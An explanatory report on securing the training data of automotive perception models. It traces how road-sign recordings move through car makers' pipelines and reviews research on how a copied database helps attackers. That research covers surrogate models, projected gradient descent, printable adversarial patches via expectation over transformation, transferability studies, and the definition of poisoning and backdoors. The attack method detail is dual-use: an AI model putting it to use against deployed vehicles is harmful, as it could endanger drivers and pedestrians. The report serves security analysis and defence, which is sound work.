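# Protecting the training data of safety-critical AI systems against attackers who know it

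## Training databases and what an attacker can know about them

A growing number of safety-critical systems, including cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants, contain models trained on recorded examples. In cars, the best-known kind is the perception model, which identifies objects, lanes, signs or free space in sensor data. The examples come from a training database, which contains the recordings, labels for what each one shows, metadata such as place and weather, and the successive versions of all of these.

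Attackers are interested in the training database because the model's behaviour derives from it. An attacker who wants a car to misread a sign can experiment on the car, but one who knows the data can do much of that work beforehand, out of the maker's sight, and use the result in the operational phase, when the trained system is in use. Keeping the data from such an attacker means protecting the whole learning pipeline, from data collection through transfer, labelling, selection and training to deployment and feedback from the field. Following one recording of a speed-limit sign shows how long this pipeline is and how many people handle the data.

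### One road sign, from the camera to the next update

From April 2026, according to BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data*, certain customer cars keep short video sequences from their exterior cameras during everyday driving if the driver has consented. The car continuously overwrites the footage until a trigger event occurs, such as a warning from the emergency brake assistant or a swerve by the driver. It then saves at most 120 seconds of video, together with radar and ultrasound data, speed, steering angle, weather, light, the time and the GPS position. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data*, a press release on a similar programme, lists full braking by the driver as a further trigger. Eckardt reported in *Volkswagen Optimizes ADAS and AD With Data From Real Traffic Situations* that the company is extending that programme to around 40 European countries. The speed-limit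 sign therefore enters the database more or less by accident, because it stood near a place where somebody braked hard.

Before upload, the car obscures faces and licence plates as far as technically possible and encrypts the file. BMW deletes the vehicle identification number soon after the file arrives but keeps the GPS position, partly to avoid collecting the same location twice. The masking protects the people in the picture but leaves the sign legible, with its coordinates attached. The only measures BMW describes that protect against an attacker interested in signs are encryption, separate storage systems, and monitored access for a limited number of people.

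That circle still has to be fairly wide. BMW may share recordings with component manufacturers, development and technology suppliers and, in individual cases, other car makers. Makers also record with their own test cars. Under Volkswagen's *Privacy Policy for the Research, Development, Testing, And Validation* of driver-assistance systems, Volkswagen and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of such systems, are jointly responsible for the test-drive recordings and keep them in their cloud environment. Volkswagen also lists development firms inside and outside the group, hosting providers and IT providers as recipients, and its notice for commercial vehicles adds suppliers of driver-assistance components. These documents, written to inform the people whom the cameras film, list the kinds of recipient but not how many firms receive the data or how much of it each one holds.

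*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps as practised at the chip maker Qualcomm. Engineers write a specification of what the database must contain. It covers labels, for example a minimum number of different traffic signs, and attributes such as whether a sign is partly hidden or which lane it applies to. It also covers conditions, namely countries, weather, day and night, and city and motorway. Selection software then searches the collected scenes for those that fill a gap in the specification or are expected to improve the model. The speed-limit sign is kept if, for instance, the database has too few signs in rain at dusk.

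An automatic labelling model then draws a box around the sign and proposes a class, other software looks for errors in these proposals, and people check the difficult cases. Some of these people work far from the car maker. The contractor TaskUs advertises annotation to developers of cars that drive themselves within set limits (*Data Labeling Solutions for Better-Performing Autonomous Driving*). The news agency AFP (2025) described the wider data-labelling trade in Kenya and Colombia, including one worker in Medellín who labels data from home for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents a task.

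Engineers then assign the labelled scene to one of three sets, used for training, tuning or the final test. Neighbouring frames from one drive must stay in the same set, or the test will overstate the model's performance. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the labels, and the one sign shifts very many of those parameters by a tiny amount. The finished model reaches customers as a software update, as Volkswagen Group explained when it first announced its programme, and the cars that receive it keep collecting data.

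Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop the data flywheel. The maker flags wrong predictions and labelling errors from the field, annotators relabel them, and engineers retrain the model and redeploy it. By their figures, Tesla's loop had taken in over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a separate model to pick out poor driving from more than 100 million autonomous miles.

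BMW records the position of each event partly to trace where a vehicle function did not respond as intended. The field data collected in the loop is therefore partly a list of the current model's mistakes, with times and coordinates, so its secrecy matters. Retraining is meant to correct these mistakes, so the list becomes outdated, though more slowly for cars that miss an update.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

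In an evasion attack, the attacker alters or chooses an input to a model already in use so that the model gets it wrong. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then classified as 80 km/h.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or changes training data or its labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts as poisoning both attacks that degrade the whole model and attacks on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that stays hidden until a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model with a backdoor might read every speed-limit sign correctly except those with a particular sticker. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are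 the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

Information security distinguishes three properties of data: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, and integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means that engineers can get the data when they need it, for example to retrain the system or investigate a crash. Poisoning violates integrity, though the attacker may never see any records except the ones he adds. Someone who steals a copy of the database violates confidentiality without changing the files.

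Gupta and Passerone list data theft as directly harming confidentiality, with no identified impact on integrity or availability. That is right for the stored data but too narrow for the car, since NIST points out that access to training data may be crucial for stronger attacks even if the attacker can modify nothing. Data theft can therefore lead to a loss of integrity in the car, for example when an attack makes it misread a sign.

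### Attacker knowledge as a tuple

How much an attacker can prepare depends on what he knows, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write this down as four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data. X is the feature set, the form in which the model receives its input, such as pixels for a camera model. The learning algorithm f includes the objective function that training minimises, and w covers both the parameters learned in training and the training settings that engineers chose. A hat marks a component that the attacker can only approximate. D̂ is a substitute dataset from a similar source, and ŵ stands for the parameters of a surrogate model that the attacker trains to stand in for the target.

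A white-box attacker knows all four components. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, typically X and f. A black-box attacker knows none of them exactly, but can usually query the system and observe its answers. Biggio and Roli assume that the grey-box attacker has only substitute data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) adds the reverse case, in which the attacker has the real training data but not the learning algorithm. Its example is a model trained on public data, but a stolen database puts the attacker in the same position.

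| Setting | Tuple | What the attacker must approximate |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | (D, X, f, w) | Nothing |
| Grey-box, substitute data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Data and parameters |
| Grey-box, substitute data and algorithm | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Everything except the features |
| Grey-box, real data | (D, X, f̂, ŵ) | Algorithm and parameters |
| Black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Everything |

Even in the black-box case, the attacker knows something about the training data. Biggio and Roli observe that someone attacking an animal classifier knows it was trained on pictures of those animals. Similarly, someone attacking a system that reads European signs knows roughly what D looks like before stealing any data.

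The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are used less consistently than the tuple. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), which Biggio and Roli class as grey-box, and allows the attacker no queries. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a grey-box attacker may know the training data and even the parameters, and lacks only knowledge of the defence mechanism. According to the German Federal Office for Information Security's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), "white-box" came to include knowledge of the defences once researchers had built attacks that adapt to them. A success rate for a "black-box" attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker had the training data.

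### Grades of knowledge about the data

The tuple has a single entry for the data, written with or without a hat, which is too coarse to describe leaks well. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) already allowed for an attacker who knows "the training set (or part of it)", and for a database handled by as many parties as the speed-limit sign was, it helps to distinguish five grades of attacker knowledge.

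With an exact copy, the attacker has every picture of the sign, its label and its coordinates. He can count how often each speed limit appears at night or from a sharp angle, check whether the maker ever recorded the sign at a particular junction, search for wrong labels, and train surrogate models on the maker's own data. What he can learn depends on which version he has, because the raw recordings include scenes that were later removed during selection, and last year's version lacks whatever the data flywheel has added since.

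A labeller, or a supplier responsible for one function, may hold only part of the database. A few thousand pictures of signs show what the camera delivers and how the maker labels it, but not what the whole database lacks. If the batch contains no signs in snow, the database may have none, or another contractor may have them.

An attacker can collect a sample from the same distribution without stealing anything. Road signs are public, and anyone can drive the same roads with a similar camera. This sample is the D̂ of the tuple. The attacker may even photograph a sign that is also in the maker's database. However, the sample lacks the maker's labels, its errors, and its selection of data, which is weighted towards moments when somebody braked hard.

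An attacker who has the list of classes and labelling rules, but none of the pictures, can still learn which distinctions the model has learned to make, such as whether electronic speed signs have their own class or whether a sign on the back of a lorry counts as relevant. The rules may also state how much of a sign a branch can cover before annotators skip it, and an attacker could try to cover slightly more than that.

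Finally, an attacker can know which conditions the data covers and which it misses. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a database without night scenes for a system that is meant to work at night. Darkness is part of that system's operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design it. The Federal Office for Information Security calls such gaps blind spots and warns that they can make a model unreliable. An attacker who knows of a blind spot may not have to alter a road sign, because he can choose a time or stretch of road that the data doesn't cover.

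These grades have no strict order of usefulness to an attacker. An attacker with an exact copy can derive all the others with some work, yet a single page stating that night scenes are missing can be more useful to one attacker than a million daytime pictures. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* claims that access to the training data alone gives the attacker an advantage over any defender, but this leaves open how large the advantage is and how much of the data it takes. We therefore have to ask separately, for each grade, what it allows an attacker to do in the operational phase and what it takes to deny it to them.

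These kinds of knowledge differ as much in how hard they are to withhold as in how much withholding them helps. To keep an exact copy of the database from an attacker, a maker has to restrict the labellers, suppliers and cloud hosts that its pipeline depends on. Nobody can stop an attacker from collecting a sample of data on public roads. The list of classes is a short document that is easy to lock away, but a driver can learn parts of it over time by watching which speed limits the car displays. The record of missing conditions is the most awkward to protect, because a maker can't safely avoid a leak by not writing it. Safety engineers need the record to find and close the gaps, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, treats completeness as a property that a dataset must have.

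## Turning a copied training set into an attack on the deployed system

To mislead a car, an attacker needs an input that the deployed model gets wrong, such as a road sign with a particular sticker on it. The copied training database contains only pictures and labels, so he uses it to train a surrogate model and then searches for a perturbation, a change to the input that misleads the surrogate. He makes the perturbation robust to printing, distance and changing light, then places it in view of the car's camera, which is the only step that has to happen near the car.

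### Training the surrogate

The attacker trains his surrogate much as the maker's engineers trained the original, starting by choosing a type of network. He can often guess which type the maker chose, though the pictures don't show it. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US research non-profit, companies often train open-source network designs on proprietary data, and their employees' papers and blog posts can reveal the design.

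The labels in a copied training set save the attacker the most work. MITRE describes how researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors without looking inside the model. They collected malware and clean files, scanned them with the product, and used its verdicts as labels to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the detector. They then used the surrogate to alter malware files, and most of the altered files got past the detector. An outsider who did the same would first have to send a large number of files to the company's servers. In a copied database every picture already has its label, so the attacker doesn't need to query the target at all. If the copy includes the maker's test set, the attacker can also test the surrogate on the scenes the maker used to test the original.

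### Projected gradient descent

The loss ℓ is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the correct label. During training, engineers keep the pictures fixed and change the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise it. For this he computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓℓ, which gives for every pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Starting from the original picture x₀, he repeats one update:

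xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η ∇ₓℓ(xₜ, y, ŵ) )

Here y is the correct label, ŵ stands for the surrogate's parameters, and η is the step size. Adding the gradient shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The step may change the picture more than the attacker wants, so the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted picture. He typically permits any picture within a distance ε of the original whose pixels all stay between black and white. If ε is 0.5 and the changes amount to a distance of 0.8, the projection shrinks them all to 62.5 per cent of their size. He then computes a new gradient for the changed picture and continues until the loss hardly rises. In the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, this typically took about a hundred rounds.

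Researchers call the method projected gradient descent, although this version increases the loss. To get a particular wrong answer, such as 80 km/h on a 30 km/h sign, the attacker instead replaces y with the label he wants and subtracts the gradient, which lowers the loss for that label.

The perturbation can be very faint. A common measure of its size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The handwritten digits that Demontis and colleagues used have 784 pixels, so a perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each pixel by less than 2 per cent of the range from black to white. It still affects the model because all 784 changes push the loss in the same direction.

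When an attack is meant for a different model, Demontis and colleagues keep raising the surrogate's loss after its first mistake, as far as ε allows, because inputs that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to mislead the target too. They also start the search from several points, since a single search can get stuck at a local maximum.

### From pixels to a printed sticker

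A perturbation computed in this way is tuned to a single picture, but an attacker outside the car can't edit the camera image and has to change the sign itself. A printer gets some of the colours wrong, the sign grows in the picture as the car approaches, the angle shifts, and the sun or the headlamps alter the brightness. Such a faint pattern rarely works after these changes.

One adjustment is to allow large changes instead of faint ones, but only to the pixels in one region of the picture. The result is a patch that the attacker can print and stick on an object.

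He also stops optimising for a single view. In each round he draws K random transformations t₁ to t_K, each of which simulates some combination of distance, angle, lighting and printing error. He applies each one to the altered picture and averages the gradients:

g = (1/K) Σ ∇ₓℓ(tᵢ(xₜ), y, ŵ)

The average g then replaces the single gradient in the update. If brightening a pixel raises the loss at ten metres but lowers it at thirty, the two effects cancel and the pixel barely changes. Changes that help the attacker in most views add up over the rounds. Researchers call this technique expectation over transformation.

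Copied recordings also help the attacker choose which transformations to simulate, which he would otherwise have to guess. A video recorded from a car approaching a sign shows the sign at decreasing distances, with the production camera's blur, colours and compression. The attacker can match his simulated transformations to such videos and digitally paste the patch into real scenes before printing it.

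In 2020, MITRE's red team, specialists who play the attacker, carried out a complete attack on a commercial face identification service. They used a valid account to find out which identities the service could recognise, trained a surrogate model on open-source data, optimised a patch with expectation over transformation, and printed it. When the patch was in front of the camera, the service made the misidentification the team had chosen. The team never had the service's training data, so a physical attack does not require a stolen database. MITRE gives no success rate, distances or lighting conditions, so readers cannot judge how reliably the patch worked.

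### Why the attack transfers

The attacker has optimised his perturbation against the wrong model, and it isn't obvious that the right one should fall for it. Demontis and colleagues explain why it often does with a short calculation. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by approximately the inner product of δ and the target's own gradient. The attacker doesn't know that gradient, so he points δ along the surrogate's gradient and gives it the length ε. The rise is then

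Δℓ ≈ ε × ‖∇ₓℓ‖ × cos φ

where ‖∇ₓℓ‖ is the length, or norm, of the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the attacker does as much damage as if he had the target itself. If they are perpendicular, it is 0 and he does none.

In an invented example, ε is 0.5 and the norm is 4. The target model classifies a sign as one of two speed limits. Its loss starts at 0.1, which for the usual loss function means that it gives the correct sign a probability of 90 per cent.

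| Cosine | Rise in loss | Loss under attack | Probability of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 61% |

The target picks the wrong sign when the cosine is 1 or 0.6, but not when it is 0.2. The attacker with the poorly aligned surrogate can still bring the rise back to 1.2 by tripling ε to 1.5, but this makes the perturbation more conspicuous.

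A cosine of 0.2 is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size. Models trained for the same task align this much because they have to rely on many of the same features. For example, a model that distinguishes an 8 from a 9 has to use the lower loop, whatever its design.

Demontis and colleagues checked this by training targets on 5,900 images of these two digits and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the target. The better the gradients were aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as one computed on the target itself. They confirmed their main findings on Android malware. Simple, strongly regularised surrogates, whose training penalises complicated solutions, produced attacks that transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of their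 data. Such models have smoother loss functions, and an attack optimised on them is less likely to exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share.

All of these models were small. The neural networks in the digit experiments had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, far fewer than a perception model has. The formula also assumes a small perturbation or a nearly linear model, but a bold printed patch is a large perturbation, and a large network is not nearly linear. The formula therefore explains what helps an attack transfer, but it can't predict how often a given patch will work on a given car.

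The surrogate and the target never shared training data in these experiments, so the results don't directly show what a stolen database adds. But Demontis and colleagues do show how it could help, by considering what happens when an attacker retrains his surrogate on a fresh sample from the same source. If the loss changes a great deal from one sample to the next, as it tends to with flexible models such as neural networks, the attack depends partly on quirks of the sample and may fail against the target. An attacker who trains on the maker's own data removes this source of difference, because his surrogate learns from the same odd pictures and labelling errors as the target. This can raise the cosine, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example. It is unlikely to reach 1, because the two networks may still differ in design, in their random starting values and in the order in which they saw the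 pictures. The stolen data also helps less if a smooth, simple surrogate is good enough for the attack, since such a model varies little between samples. Measuring the effect would require experiments that vary how much training data the surrogate and the target share.

Stolen data can change only the cosine in the formula. The norm depends on how the maker trained the target. If stronger regularisation lowers the norm from 4 to 2, every rise in the table halves, even for an attacker with a perfect surrogate.

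### Testing out of sight

Even if a stolen database raised the cosine only slightly, the attacker could still use it to train a surrogate and test attacks on that. Without a surrogate, he has to test on the target. An online service can log each query and block an account that sends thousands of strange ones. With a car, each test means putting an altered sign in front of a real camera and watching how the vehicle responds.

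With the data, the attacker can train several surrogate models of different designs, optimise the patch on some of them and test it on the rest. A patch that misleads models it was not optimised for is more likely to mislead the deployed system too. The attacker discards failed patches in private, so the maker first sees the finished attack. MITRE notes that such preparation is hard to counter because much of it happens offline. The maker's best chance to notice it is when the attacker copies the data, provided the maker records access to the servers that hold it.

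### The Microsoft exercise

In a February 2021 talk, Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft described a case in which training data was enough to mount an attack. Microsoft's red team had attacked an internal system for allocating cloud hardware, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021). Users requested computing resources through a web portal, and a model decided which physical machine would host each container or virtual machine.

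The team started with valid credentials, assuming a real attacker could get them through phishing or a reused password. It found that anyone could read the training data and key pieces of the data-collection part of the model, which was enough to build a replica. Anderson called the replica a "poor man's" model and said it was probably not identical to the one in production. The team didn't know what logging and monitoring the real service had, so it used the replica to look for resource requests that would lead the model to overload one machine.

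Once it had found such requests, the team submitted them to the real service from a different account. The containers it obtained could then use as much processor time and memory as possible, which would have left other customers' containers on the same machine short of both. This denial of service required no change to the model or its data. It is an evasion attack, even though it involved no images, because the model made a poor decision about a permissible request.

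MITRE's catalogue describes a Microsoft exercise that appears to be the same one, although neither account mentions the other. In both, the team wanted to disrupt an internal Azure service, used a valid account, prepared its inputs offline and then replayed them successfully on the live system. According to MITRE, however, the team found and copied out both the training data and the target model's file.

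Published sources don't establish which version is right. MITRE gives no references for its entry. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, also mentions the model file and lists its source as "None", but it credits the report to Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, which is Anderson's group. The entry is also unlikely to be a garbled version of his talk, because MITRE dates it to 23 October 2020, the day after Microsoft announced the matrix in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), and Anderson spoke more than three months later.

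Anderson's version is the more coherent of the two, since a team that had the production model would have had little reason to build an inferior copy. The "key pieces" he mentioned may also be what MITRE calls the model file. If the team had the complete model, this was a white-box attack and is little evidence of the value of training data. If it had only the data, the exercise is a real instance of the grey-box setting (D, X, f̂, ŵ), against a working service rather than a benchmark. The service was still an easier target than a car, because the team could type in exactly the request it wanted, whereas a patch has to work despite printing errors and weather.

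Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, concluded from the engagement that the conventional protections of access control and permissions remain the most important ones for systems that use machine learning. He also recommended sanity checks on the model's output, such as a rule that stops the model from overloading a machine, whatever it predicts.

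Anderson also co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the best-known case against taking gradient attacks too seriously. It argues that the few recorded real-world attackers mostly guess or use crude rules of thumb. According to MITRE, the makers of some phishing pages got past a model that recognises company logos by restyling the company's name or by blurring or cropping the logo, but other parts of the detection system caught the pages. The paper also quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that optimising an attack takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable signature.

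This is good evidence about spam and phishing, where an attacker loses almost nothing by failing and can try again. It applies less well to attacks on road signs, where each failed attempt requires a trip to the site and leaves a patch that someone could find. That gives the attacker more reason to test guesses at home on a surrogate model.

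## How much knowledge of the data adds to an attack

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target model's training data should get attacks that transfer better. For a long time hardly anyone measured how much better, because most researchers assumed the attacker had that data. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) criticizes this assumption as unrealistic, because it gives an attacker who knows nothing about the model every image used to train it. In practice, an attacker is more likely to know the type of model than the data.

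A few earlier studies had used separate data for the attacker and the maker. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that many attacks carry over between networks trained on separate halves of one dataset, and Demontis and colleagues also used separate samples. Their results show that an attacker can succeed without the maker's data. Researchers have to repeat the same attack with different amounts of the maker's data to find out what that data adds.

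### From no shared pictures to all of them

Richards and colleagues did this with four collections of small pictures. Fashion-MNIST shows clothing and CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, each in 10 classes, while CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet have 100 classes each. For every test they trained a surrogate and a target, and set how many classes the two models had in common and how many training pictures they shared within those classes. Each model received half of the original data, so its training set stayed the same size whatever the overlap. The two models trained on the same half when the overlap was full and on different halves when there was none.

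The attacker then ran projected gradient descent on the surrogate for up to 1,000 rounds, without querying the target. Richards and colleagues measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy. They repeated each combination five times, with a new random choice of classes and pictures, and calculated the correlation between success and the amount shared. A correlation of 1 means success rises in a straight line as the overlap grows, 0 means there is no such trend, and a negative value means success falls.

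| Dataset | Classes | Correlation of success with shared data | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, shared data helped the attacker roughly as expected. On CIFAR-10, the attack did better with no pictures shared than with all pictures shared, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this.

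Two features of the experiments could explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class as CIFAR-10, so what a model learns about a class depends more on which pictures it happens to get. Training also lasted longer on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, with 200 passes through the data compared with 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Fashion-MNIST, which gives a network more opportunity to learn details specific to individual pictures. The experiments can't separate these two explanations, but either would fit the argument of Demontis and colleagues that the choice of sample matters most when the loss varies widely from one sample to the next.

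A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect, since 0.8 could describe a rise of five percentage points or fifty. The pattern was also uneven. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack reached a 35 per cent success rate when the models shared half of their classes and three quarters of the data in them, but it did worse with the same classes and all of the data.

The attacks could also change each pixel by a large amount, up to 0.3 on what is normally a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A change of that size makes a picture hard for almost any model to classify, and Richards and colleagues don't compare it with random noise of the same strength, so part of the measured success may not come from the surrogate. They also gave the attacker the target's exact architecture. On the full ImageNet collection, they had the resources for only one run per combination, with at most a tenth of the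 classes shared.

### Unknown classes and the masked attack

When the two models shared few classes, the results varied widely between the five runs. An attacker with a single attempt therefore has to allow for a result well below the average.

An attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know the target's classes, because gradient descent moves an image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach in the surrogate. If the surrogate has classes for two similar breeds of dog, gradient descent will probably push a picture of one breed towards the other. If the target has no class for the second breed, that change may have little effect on its output.

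Richards and colleagues therefore changed the attack. In each round, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and computes a step, repeats this with a hundred different selections, and averages the steps. The attack can no longer depend on any one wrong answer. Expectation over transformation similarly averages over distances and lighting.

With this masked attack, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, while success rose steadily with the amount of shared data. An attacker can also estimate a lower bound on his chance of success by training two models of his own that share few classes and no pictures, then attacking one with the other. A secret list of classes is less valuable to a maker because an attacker can make up for not knowing it with roughly a hundred times as much computation, though he can't make up for missing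 data in the same way.

### The effect in percentage points

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, measured how much several kinds of knowledge help an attacker. The researchers ran a one-step gradient attack on a small network that classified 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, giving the attacker different information each time.

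| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

An attacker who knew the architecture gained five points from having the training data, and one who had guessed the architecture wrongly gained two. An attacker with neither the data nor the right architecture still did most of the damage he could have done with access to the model itself. He lost another two points when Zhang and colleagues blurred his training pictures to imitate a different camera.

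Differences of two points may be chance in a test of one small network, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary. Their figures may also understate how much data helps an attacker on other tasks, because they used CIFAR-10, the only dataset on which Richards and colleagues found that shared data didn't help at all. The gap might be considerably wider on a task with a hundred classes.

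The RAND study lists high knowledge requirements among the reasons such attacks are difficult in the field. Its success rates hardly support this, but the work involved does, because an attacker without the data has to find, label and check his own collection before he can start.

### Architecture, class balance and source

An attacker may be wrong about more than the data. In 2018 Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model, which describes an attacker by what he knows of the features, the algorithm and the instances (the training records), and by his leverage, meaning which features he can change. Later authors disagree about what the FAIL experiments tested. According to Richards and colleagues, the experiments varied the attacker's share of the data only for poisoning, between 70 and 100 per cent. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues describe FAIL as a study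 of evasion.

Alecci and colleagues' own attacker model, DUMB, covers the dataset's source, the model's architecture and the balance between classes. Each can match the target's or differ from it, which makes eight cases. The researchers collected pictures from Google and from Bing for three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances, then ran nearly 13,000 tests. The cases with different sources come close to that of an attacker who gathers his own pictures of road signs, because his data covers the same subject as the target's but a different person selected it.

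The attacks transferred best when both models had the same architecture, even if one was trained on Google's pictures and the other on Bing's. When the architectures differed, most attacks nearly failed, even with data from the same source. Architecture mattered more than data here, whereas in the RAND test the two mattered about equally.

Alecci and colleagues also conclude that an attacker who creates his own data may succeed somewhat less often, but their evidence is weak. Their statistical test compares attacks from Bing models on Google models with attacks in the opposite direction. In both cases the attacker's data comes from a different source than the target model's, so the test can show that the direction matters but not how much the mismatch lowers his success rate.

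Class balance had a clearer effect. When one class made up only a fifth of the target's training data, attackers could easily get its pictures misclassified as the common class, but the reverse was extremely hard. An attacker who knows the proportions in a sign database therefore knows which mistakes to aim for. He can guess some of these proportions from how often each sign appears on the road, but he can't guess how far the maker's selection software has evened them out.

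### Attacks without the original data

Some attackers use no data from the task. Alecci and colleagues mention perturbations that other researchers computed on paintings, cartoons or medical images and that misled models trained on ordinary photographs. They also describe data-free attacks, in which one network generates images, the target model labels them, and the surrogate trains on the labeled images. These attacks need a large number of queries instead of stolen data, so they are better suited to attacking an online service than a moving car.

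An attacker may not need a surrogate. Alecci and colleagues compared seven published attacks with six crude changes to the images, such as blurring, noise or a black square in a random position. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the crude change worked better than the published attack, mostly where the surrogate and the target had different architectures. The black square worked best of the six, though it also altered the images most visibly.

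Zhang and colleagues found something similar with radar images. They simulated placing a corner reflector on top of military vehicles. This is a cheap metal object, about 30 centimetres wide, that shows up as a bright spot. The detection model's average precision, a combined measure of finding and identifying the vehicles, fell from 57 to 32 per cent. The method requires no knowledge of the model or its data, but it also stopped working once the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, which brought average precision back to 56 per cent.

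### Hardened surrogates

How an attacker trains his surrogate can also matter a great deal. Adversarial training, a common defence, hardens a model by adding attacked pictures to its training data so that it learns to classify them correctly. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, examined what happens when the attacker hardens his surrogate this way. Using 2,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed attacks on eight surrogates, half of them hardened, and tried the attacks on 16 larger targets.

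| Surrogate | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Hardened targets withstood attacks from ordinary surrogates fairly well, but they lost another 35 points when the attacker switched to a hardened surrogate. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features each model relies on. In a picture of an ostrich, the hardened model relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one relied more on the texture of the feathers and the background. Different models are more likely to share the large features, so an attack on those features carries over. Richards and colleagues found a related effect in 2021. When they hardened both models, the target became up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack, with the largest losses where the models shared few classes.

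The 35 points don't mean that a hardened model is useless, because Awad and colleagues hardened their models against changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 and attacked them with changes of 16, so some failure was to be expected. They also trained every model on ImageNet, so the attacker always had the target's data. It is still unknown whether a hardened surrogate trained on other data would do as well. If it did, an attacker could gain more from a published training method than from stolen training data.

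### Four commercial cars

All of these experiments used research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They drove the cars at 5 mph across the roof of a car park towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Patches on the signs were meant to hide them from the car's sign recognition.

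The team rebuilt three attacks that had transferred between research models, and computed each on two surrogate models trained on public data. Only one of the cars recognises both types of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, always on sunny afternoons.

Two of the 30 combinations worked. Both made the same car miss the stop sign in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks worked. One of the successful attacks had transferred between research models in fewer than a fifth of cases, while the attack with the best published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

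Wang and colleagues suspect that sign memory is a major cause. Once three of the cars had detected a sign for a second, they stored its type and position until they had driven past it, even if the researchers took the sign away and waited a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work all the way along the approach. If it works with probability x in each of m separate stretches, the chance that it works in all of them is

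P(hidden) = xᵐ

A patch that works 80 per cent of the time in each of five stretches therefore hides the sign on only 33 per cent of approaches. A forged sign has the opposite advantage, because the car only has to detect it once:

P(forged sign accepted) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

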